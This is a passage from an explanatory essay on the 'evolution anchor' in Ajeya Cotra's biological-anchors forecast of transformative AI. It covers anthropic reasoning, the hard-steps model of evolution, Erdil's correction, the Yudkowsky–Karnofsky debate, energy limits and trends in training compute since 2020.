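A success rate of one in N therefore multiplies the expected computation by up to N. The factor can be much smaller than N. If the other 999,999 planets never got beyond bacteria, they performed no neural computation, and the total for all million planets is still 1e41 FLOP. An engineer may also have better ways to raise the odds than repeating the entire run. The correction applies only to a rerun, because animals on Earth never had the energy for 1e47 FLOP, whatever N is.

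The inhabitants can't work out N from their own success, because anyone who tries must live on a planet that succeeded. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, compare intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. Sonar's presence on Earth is some evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve, because people could have evolved on a planet without it. The presence of intelligence doesn't provide the same evidence, because people couldn't have evolved on a planet without intelligence.

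### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for this inference, which lead to very different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

Imagine two possible universes, each with a billion planets that have life. In the easy universe, half of those planets produce a civilisation, for a total of 500 million. In the hard universe, one in a million does, for a total of 1,000. All the civilisations have the same population. Before you consider your own existence, you think the two universes are equally likely.

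Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as everyone who belongs to an evolved civilisation. In both universes, all these observers live on a planet where intelligence evolved. You would expect to find yourself on such a planet in either universe, so the odds stay at one to one.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy universe has 500,000 times as many, so the odds become 500,000 to one in its favour. If the hard universe had one civilisation per 10^1000 planets, the odds would be around 10^1000 to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't this hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made the hard universe a trillion trillion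 times more likely.

Shulman's slides include an example that makes SIA look natural. A radio show flips a coin, then calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The same reasoning may not apply to existing, because people in the directory exist whether or not they are called, and most of them notice that they weren't, but there is no similar group of people waiting to exist. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it, though some defenders accept this.

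SSA has problems too. Its answers can depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. It is also neutral in the example only if the universe is large enough for the hard case to produce somebody. If there were only one planet with life, the chance that anyone exists would be a half in the easy case and one in a million in the hard case. Our existence would then favour the easy case by 500,000 to one under SSA as well.

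SIA makes extreme values of N very unlikely but doesn't reduce N to one. A civilisation that spreads across space, or runs computer simulations of people, could produce enormous numbers of observers. A few such civilisations might use most of the available resources, and then additional ones would add few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Under SSA, the answer depends much more on the details of Earth's history.

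### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find impressive brains in other lineages. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, is therefore still evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, despite this selection effect.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. From that start, octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, as well as good memories and the ability to use tools. Our line split from the crows' line about 300 million years ago and from the elephants' about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food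 out of a tube. Elephants use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

Several lineages besides our own seem to have evolved from the first nervous systems to brains like those of crows and elephants. Shulman and Bostrom take this as good evidence that the path was not extremely difficult. If it had needed one-in-a-million luck, our own ancestors' success would still be no surprise, because we could not be here without it. But the chance of a second lineage succeeding on the same planet would be about one in a million.

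The evidence doesn't cover what those animals inherited from an ancestor they share with us. This includes neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, so neurons could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. (Some biologists think that comb jellies evolved them separately, which would weaken this point.) The shared ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made larger brains possible later. For instance, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, inherited from a common ancestor. Crows and elephants may also share more recent luck, if large brains became worthwhile on land only after an impact killed off most of the dinosaurs.

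The evidence also doesn't cover human-level intelligence, which has evolved only once. An octopus's brain might work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program can beat any human without being a step towards general intelligence. The lack of a second human-level species isn't strong evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, though, because the first species to reach it tends to take over the niche, and humans have caused many extinctions. Shulman's slides leave three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human was hard, or our wormlike ancestor was lucky enough to have a design that could be extended.

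### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

Timing is the other evidence that remains informative despite the selection effect. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter showed in 1983 that on planets where intelligence evolves, hard steps should be spread roughly evenly over the habitable period, however hard each one is.

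Take a single step with a constant chance λ of happening each year, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it has happened by year t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt if t is much shorter than the average wait. Now look only at the planets where it happened before habitability ended in year T:

chance that it happened by year t = λt ÷ λT = t ÷ T

The difficulty λ cancels out, so on the successful planets the step is equally likely to happen at any time in the habitable period, whether the average wait is 100 billion years or 100 trillion.

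The same thing happens with n hard steps that have to occur in order. The chance that all of them happen in time is approximately:

λ1 × λ2 × ... × λn × T^n ÷ n!

Given that they do, every possible set of dates is equally likely. The dates behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T and then numbered from left to right. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T ÷ (n + 1). The last gap runs from the final step to the end of habitability.

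In *Must Early Life Be Easy* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied this result to the major transitions in Earth's history. He explained it with a burglar who picks five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If we count only the cases where the burglar opens all five within an hour, the two easy locks still take about as long as usual, but the three hard ones each take around a quarter of an hour, and so would a lock that normally takes a million years.

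Earth will probably remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, until the brightening Sun makes it too hot. That is roughly a fifth of its total habitable period of about 5.5 billion years. If a fifth of the period is a typical gap, there are five gaps and four hard steps. The chance that n random points all leave at least the last fifth of the line empty is 0.8^n:

| Hard steps | Chance of at least a fifth of the time being left |
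|---|---|
| 1 | 80 per cent |
| 4 | 41 per cent |
| 7 | 21 per cent |
| 12 | 7 per cent |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

The timing is therefore strong evidence against dozens of hard steps, but it is little help in distinguishing between one and seven. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how the estimates changed. Carter first suggested only one or two steps, because scientists then thought that Earth had another 4 billion years. Later estimates were four and then five or six, and one analysis found that as many as 12 would fit the evidence.

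This helps estimate the resources a rerun would need because it rules out luck having helped at every stage. If evolution had needed hundreds of separate strokes of extraordinary luck, intelligence should have appeared much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. But a few hard steps can still make N enormous, since the dates reveal almost nothing about how hard each step was.

### Were there any hard steps?

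Carter concluded that the typical wait for intelligence to evolve is probably far longer than a planet's habitable period. On Earth it took about 4 billion years, which is close to the 5 or 6 billion years for which the planet stays habitable. The pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star depend on unrelated processes, so there is no obvious reason why these times should be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, it should have appeared early in Earth's history. If it usually takes far longer, it almost never evolves, but where it does, it has to appear before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

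Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned this argument into a calculation using four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. Their prior, the probabilities they assigned before looking at the dates of the transitions, gave equal weight to each factor of ten in the average wait for each one. They then updated it on the dates, allowing for the fact that we could only observe a history in which all four transitions happened. They found that the average waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. With priors they consider reasonable, there is a substantial chance that intelligence evolves on fewer than one in 1e24 habitable planets, which would probably make us alone in the observable universe.

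The size of that number depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the average wait for one transition could be anything up to 1e19 years. The dates make waits far below a billion years unlikely, because a transition that usually takes a million years wouldn't have taken a billion. Waits far above 10 billion years all fit the dates about equally well. The range from a billion to 1e19 years spans ten factors of ten, and the transition is hard in nine of them. If the longest wait allowed were 1e11 years, it would be hard in only one of two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these limits is an assumption. They defend very long waits because a transition might need a precise combination of many rare events, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of events.

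They also list what could overturn their conclusion, including a model that explains the long delays without rare chance events. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose such a model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They suggest that there were no hard steps, and that our ancestors had to wait for the environment to change. Early Earth was probably uninhabitable for complex cells and animals as well as for people. As conditions changed, new kinds of life became possible and then evolved fairly quickly. In that case, Mills and colleagues say, humans arrived "on time", neither early nor late.

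A delay of this kind changes the number of hard steps that the timing implies. If the air contained too little oxygen for animals until 800 million years ago, the period in which animals could evolve intelligence lasts 1.9 billion years, of which 1.1 billion are left. Because more than half of the period remains, the formula gives fewer than one hard step for it instead of four. The fact that complex cells appeared only once is also weaker evidence than it seems, because other lineages that evolved something similar may have died out or lost the competition.

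In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps*, Hanson maintains that a sequence of roughly three to nine hard steps explains most of the facts reasonably well. He accepts that fewer steps would be enough if delays took up part of the time. Both accounts can therefore be partly right, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the wait was for oxygen and how much for luck.

The disagreement matters less for estimating the computation needed to rerun evolution than it does for the search for aliens. It would be a mistake to multiply Cotra's figure of 1e41 FLOP by 1e24 to get 1e65 FLOP, because three of the four transitions that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues studied happened before there were any neurons. A planet where one of those transitions never happens adds nothing to a count of neural computation, and an engineer doesn't need to evolve living cells. Cotra's figure would be too low only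 if luck played a part in the evolution of brains.

### Erdil's correction

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil argued that to allow for luck, upper bounds like Cotra's and his own energy-based estimate of 1e45 FLOP should be divided by the chance that this much computation produces human intelligence. In an infinite universe, that chance could be arbitrarily small. A commenter suggested that evolution might equally have been unlucky, which would widen the range of estimates without moving its middle. Erdil replied that the absence of visible aliens points to good luck somewhere, though all of it may have come in an early step like the origin of life.

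Ahuja and Schmidt report that he arrived at a correction of between zero and six orders of magnitude, which would put Cotra's anchor between 1e41 and 1e47 FLOP. The upper figure combines a model of Hanson's with a comment by John Schulman. Hanson assumes that some civilisations expand rapidly and visibly across space, and estimates how common they are from the date we appeared and the absence of visible aliens. The model's median scenario has one such civilisation for every 1e20 planets and about six hard steps (plausibly three to 12). Schulman commented that running N separate computations and keeping the best one is much less useful than running a single computation N times as long.

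A case with two hard steps shows why. Suppose each step, once it becomes possible, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening during a planet's habitable period. The chance that both happen in order is about one in 2 million, so it takes about 1.4 million planets to have an even chance of at least one success. A single planet that stayed habitable for about 1,700 times as long would also have an even chance, with about an eight-hundredth of the total habitable time. It needs less time because the first step is kept until the second happens, whereas most of the planets that complete the first step stop being habitable before the second, and their progress is lost.

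In the hard-steps formula, the chance of success grows in proportion to T^n. If one planet in N succeeds, a single run therefore has to be longer by a factor of roughly N^(1/n), the nth root of N. With Hanson's 1e20 planets, this gives:

| Hard steps | Extra length of the run | Cotra's anchor after the correction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e20 times | 1e61 |
| 3 | 5 million times | 5e47 |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2e44 |
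| 12 | 50 times | 5e42 |

These factors are slightly too low, because the chance of success grows more slowly as it approaches one. With six steps, a run must be about 4,000 times as long to have an even chance of success. With three steps, the low end of Hanson's range, the run must be longer by 6.7 orders of magnitude, slightly above Erdil's limit of six. A rerun wouldn't have to simulate trillions of years, since a larger population could also speed up each step if its members can pass on what they find.

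Erdil argues against any correction for luck because the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, whereas hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. If there were four hard steps, with human intelligence as the last, the chance of it taking 10 million years or less would be about 0.7 per cent. Erdil adds that gaps as short as the one between apes and humans would imply around 100 hard steps, which is very unlikely given the time left on Earth. On this view, any luck our ancestors had came earlier, and the change from ape to human was ordinary evolution.

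The weak point in Erdil's argument is the date when the wait for the last step began. The argument works if that step needed an ape's brain and hands, because the wait was then short. But if it needed only a fairly large brain, some lineage could have taken it at any time in the last few hundred million years, and it happened to occur recently. Shulman and Bostrom conclude more cautiously from the same model that there was probably at most one hard step since our split from chimpanzees. One would be enough to make N very large. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how such a step could have happened. Selection gradually improves an easy part of the brain that works with a crude version of a hard part, and then a much better version of the hard part appears by luck.

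The hard steps may not be evenly spaced either. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps come closer together towards the present on planets where intelligence evolves. The increase in complexity over the last 500 million years could then include hard steps that the usual model overlooks.

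The correction for longer runs also assumes that evolution can keep trying until it succeeds. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case where it can't. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over, and only one design in a million can be extended to human-level intelligence. Most planets are then stuck with a poor design, and more time doesn't help. The dates on the successful planets would look normal, so the timing evidence wouldn't reveal this kind of luck. Convergent evolution wouldn't reveal it either, because octopuses, crows and elephants would all have inherited the same good design. An engineer would have to start again about a million times, which brings back the full factor of N, although many failures might be recognisable long before the end of a run.

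Erdil's range therefore depends on Hanson's estimate of one expanding civilisation per 1e20 planets, on there being at least three hard steps, and on each step being open to repeated attempts. Hanson's estimate probably overstates the rarity of intelligence, because some civilisations may never expand. It also includes any luck that came before there were brains. But if the only hard step was evolving a brain that can be extended to human level, a longer run has no advantage over many separate ones, and a correction of six orders of magnitude could be far too small.

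## Use the figure in a forecast of AI

Cotra estimated evolution's computation because she wanted to forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows, so she gave weights to several hypotheses, each of which spreads its probability over a wide range.
2. Lower the requirement year by year as algorithms improve.
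3. Project how many FLOP the best-funded developer could buy in each year, given falling chip prices and rising budgets.
4. For any given year, add up the probability of all the requirements that the developer could meet.

The forecast depends heavily on the second and third steps. At her 2020 price of about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, 1e41 FLOP would cost 1e24 dollars, roughly ten billion times the world's annual economic output.

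Three of the hypotheses for the first step assume a neural network that uses about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in the horizon, which is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain growing to adulthood | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
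| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

*Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that the forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

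### How the weight changes the date

If each median is exact, a developer who can afford 1e35 FLOP in a given year has enough for four of the hypotheses, which have a combined weight of 65 per cent. Raising the evolution anchor's weight to 20 per cent and shrinking the other weights in proportion would reduce that total to 58 per cent, so the forecast would reach any given probability later. Ahuja and Schmidt also say that giving the anchor more weight lengthens the forecast, because it requires the most computation of any hypothesis.

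The anchor mostly affects the chance that transformative AI arrives very late, and it has much less effect on the middle of the forecast. In this simplified version, the median requirement stays at 3e34 FLOP until the anchor's weight passes 31 per cent. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective, reports that the full model's estimates barely change if one keeps only the hypothesis of a brain-like model with a horizon of hours to days.

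Of the two 10 per cents at the bottom of the table, the first is the chance that the requirement is about as large as the evolution anchor predicts. The second is the chance that it is larger, in which case Cotra assumes nobody builds transformative AI this century. She therefore gives a 90 per cent chance that the anchor's amount or less would be enough. She thought someone could defend 75 per cent, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50 per cent or less.

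Ahuja and Schmidt call the anchor a "soft upper bound" on the computation that people should need. Epoch AI uses the same phrase for the date when training a single big model would produce transformative AI, since another method might produce it sooner. Both bounds are soft because they could turn out to be too low.

### The premise about efficiency

The forecast uses the anchor, 1e41 FLOP, both as an estimate of the computation required and as an upper bound on it. The estimate is good only if human designs and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. For the upper bound, they only have to be at least as efficient. That premise is much easier to defend, although the bound also assumes that the environment adds little computation and that our ancestors weren't unusually lucky.

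Cotra thought engineers could do better than natural selection, for example by using smaller populations or tests with less random noise. But she left the median at 1e41, partly to make up for computation she might have missed, such as that needed to simulate the DNA of early animals with very few neurons. She called this "an easy fudge". The 1e41 figure is therefore an estimate of the computation animals performed, with no net adjustment for how engineers work. By contrast, she set the median for the lifetime hypothesis about a thousand times above her estimate of the computation a growing brain performs, because existing models already needed far more experience than a person does.

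Her best evidence for the efficiency premise was that computers had already learned some of the things animals evolved to do, such as recognising objects, with far less computation. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. At the anchor's rate of 1e25 FLOP per second, animals perform that much in a hundredth of a second. This is good evidence about particular skills, but weaker evidence about learning new skills as quickly as a person does, which she thought might need evolution's long horizons.

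Efficiency isn't enough, because somebody also has to get the method working. Ahuja and Schmidt quote Cotra as willing to claim that researchers could probably turn the algorithms of 2020 into a transformative model within a few years of trying, if they had as much data as they wanted and an amount of computation somewhere between one human lifetime's and evolution's. She said her forecasting model wouldn't be useful to anyone who thought this unlikely.

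### Does the number constrain anything?

In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued against using natural selection's computation to forecast AI. People who build AI will use some computation in their own brains to invent designs, and more to run those designs. He thought this was so unlike natural selection that there was no point in comparing the totals. As an example of how such comparisons fail, he noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

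Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker where Cotra worked, disagreed. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explains why he finds the method useful even though he accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He answered Yudkowsky along the same lines, arguing that the forecast assumes only that by the time developers can afford the expensive route, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. He also saw good reason to believe that people can use computation at least as effectively as evolution did.

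He said he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and if machines had only recently come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power consumption. He thought computation was the better measure, and that the main benefit of more power would be more computation.

Karnofsky is right that a difference in method doesn't refute an upper bound. If a simulation of evolution could produce intelligence with 1e41 operations, then 1e41 is enough, even if developers end up using another method. But the bound doesn't help predict how much computation another method will need, so Yudkowsky's objection does count against 1e41 as an estimate. The bound also depends on having a simulation that would produce intelligence if left to run, and nobody has one.

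Even a distant upper bound affects the probabilities. Suppose someone knows only that the requirement lies between today's largest training runs and the bound, and spreads their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. Each gets 5 per cent if there are twenty but 2.5 per cent if there are forty, which halves the chance that the next few factors of ten will be enough. Raising the bound from 1e41 to 1e60 would therefore lower that chance significantly, but by far less than nineteen orders of magnitude.

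Yudkowsky also doubted that the methods of 2020 would work at any scale. He expected GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, to stop improving not far above its existing level if developers scaled the same design to the size of a brain. Karnofsky thought a similar design, though not necessarily the same one, would be a strong contender after decades of further innovation.

So far the evidence favours Karnofsky on this point. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the scaling trends have mostly held and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. This evidence is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT-3's design, because since 2024 developers have also improved their systems by letting them use more computation while working on an answer. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than the 2050s. Yudkowsky had reasoned that if existing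 methods were going to take that long, somebody would find better ones first.

### A space that someone can search

Jennifer Lin's objection that nobody knows how to specify the space of brain designs also bears on whether researchers could get general intelligence out of 1e41 FLOP. They would need a space that contains a general intelligence and that some method can search efficiently. Lin thinks evolution explored a much larger space than that of the algorithms of 2020.

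The two requirements conflict because a larger space is more likely to contain what the researchers want but is harder to search. Lin's suggested upper limit, the computation needed to test every design, is too large to be useful even for a worm's nervous system. The worm's 302 neurons could have 90,902 one-way connections between them. If each is either present or absent, there are 2^90,902 possible wirings, a number with more than 27,000 digits. A useful limit has to come from a method that skips nearly all of them, so the limit depends on whether that method works in the chosen space.

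Neural networks give a partial answer. Researchers can specify the space of all settings of a large network's parameters, and Cotra points out that simple gradient methods had already found settings with many useful abilities. She also notes the risk, raised by Lin's objection, that the space might contain a transformative model surrounded by so many mediocre ones that any available method gets stuck.

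Ahuja and Schmidt also report a reply from Carl Shulman and another commenter, who argue that progress in AI software has depended mostly on hardware. On this view, researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation fairly soon after they have access to it, so a missing idea wouldn't delay them for long. Lin thinks the necessary breakthroughs could take much longer than 30 years.

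Progress since 2020 has weakened Lin's objection, because networks trained by gradient methods can now do far more. The objection still has some force, because there may be things a human brain can do that no such network could. Someone who accepts the objection should put more weight on the last row of the table. Raising that row from 10 to 25 per cent and shrinking the others in proportion would lower the 65 per cent in the earlier example to 54.

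Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, makes the opposite adjustment. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he would cut the anchor's weight to 3 per cent because evolutionary algorithms are so much less efficient than the methods developers use. In the same example, his change raises the 65 per cent to 70.

Hobbhahn's argument is sound where developers can calculate gradients, and it makes 1e41 a worse estimate of the computation required but a safer upper bound. If modern training is many orders of magnitude more efficient than natural selection, the requirement is unlikely to be near 1e41 and even less likely to exceed it. His 3 per cent is therefore compatible with Karnofsky's view that the number is useful as a bound.

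### What Winfield's energy argument rules out

Winfield argued that evolving human-level AI would take too much energy. He accepted that the amount wouldn't be directly comparable to what nature used, so he also worked upwards from a small artificial example. Evolving a controller of about 100 artificial neurons for a simulated robot might take 1,000 generations of 100 individuals. An ordinary computer could do this in ten hours using 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules per fitness test.

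He estimated that testing something with as many connections as a human brain would take 1e10 to 1e12 times as much energy. With the same population and number of generations, the whole search would then use 0.09 to 9 exajoules, less than 2 per cent of the energy humanity used in 2010. The low end is close to the 0.1 exajoules that he later multiplied by a million, so his prohibitive total of 100,000 exajoules depends mostly on that factor. He had reasons for a large factor, including that more complex creatures take longer to test, but no data to calculate it from.

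His conclusion is much easier to support for a search as large as the evolution anchor. If today's chips perform roughly 5e11 FLOP per joule, allowing for cooling and idle time, then 1e41 FLOP would take 2e11 exajoules, or nearly 400 million years of world energy use at the 2010 rate. Better chips alone can't reduce this enough. Even at the Landauer limit, with a hundred bits erased per FLOP, a computer at room temperature would need 29,000 exajoules, or about 54 years of energy use at the same rate. A search this large can't serve as a fallback plan unless better algorithms enormously reduce the computation required or somebody builds large reversible computers.

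None of this limits methods that don't use evolution, such as training a network by gradient descent, which doesn't require a population of creatures or thousands of generations. At the same efficiency, a training run of 5e26 FLOP takes about 0.001 exajoules, a hundredth of Winfield's starting figure. If evolving human-level AI takes too much energy, developers have a strong reason to use other methods, but the energy figures don't show whether those methods will succeed.

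### What has happened since 2020

The forecast's largest error, which had little to do with evolution, was underestimating the growth of effective computation, meaning the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, because each year the amount of computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Her forecast for algorithms, which she had researched least, relied mainly on a single paper about image recognition, where most of the easy improvements had already been made.

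The effect on the dates is large. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, effective computation takes 21 years to grow from there to 3e34 FLOP and 32 years to reach 1e41. At 10.7-fold, it takes 11 and 17 years. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, and Yudkowsky's essay uses 1e43, but Cotra's median is 1e41.)

The faster trend probably can't continue until it reaches the anchor. After 17 years, a single training run would take about 5e32 actual FLOP, which on today's chips would use as much energy as the world used in two years. The forecast also allowed better algorithms to lower the evolution requirement by at most about five orders of magnitude by 2100. Algorithms that became three times as efficient every year would reach that limit in a little over ten years.

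As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train a model was about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The anchor is 200 trillion times as large. At the anchor's rate of computation, Grok 4's training equals 50 seconds of animal life. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar comparison with GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, or about two seconds. They wrote that the anchor, taken literally, implies that such a model should be able to do only about as much as the world's nematodes do in that time.

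The gap is smaller after adjusting for better algorithms. The anchor is the computation needed with the methods of 2020. Algorithms became three times as efficient each year for the next five years, so a FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as about 240 did in 2020. With this adjustment, Grok 4's training used the equivalent of about 1e29 FLOP, which leaves a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. Newer systems may have used more computation than Grok 4, but even a hundredfold increase would leave a gap of at least ten orders of magnitude.

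Current systems can do much more than a worm. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and measures the length of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) estimates that the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Researchers still disagree about whether any system matches human intelligence, and success on software tasks doesn't settle the question.

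If a current system matches human intelligence, the computation required was many orders of magnitude below 1e41 FLOP, and the anchor was a valid upper bound but a poor estimate. If none does, we know only that the abilities these systems have took far less computation than the anchor. The missing abilities might need a little more, or they might need more than 1e41 FLOP. Only a failure at 1e41 FLOP could refute the bound, and nobody can perform that much computation to test it.

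Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is another reason we can't use the comparison to judge how hard evolution's search was. If a model trains on ten trillion words, and each took a person one second to write, the writers' brains performed about 1e28 FLOP while writing, twenty times as much as Grok 4's training. Adding the upbringing of a billion writers, at 1e24 FLOP each, gives 1e33 FLOP. That is still 100 million times less than the anchor, but natural selection had already produced those writers' brains. The 14 orders of magnitude are good evidence that developers who have human writing to learn from don't need to repeat evolution's search, but much weaker evidence about how much computation the search would take without that writing.
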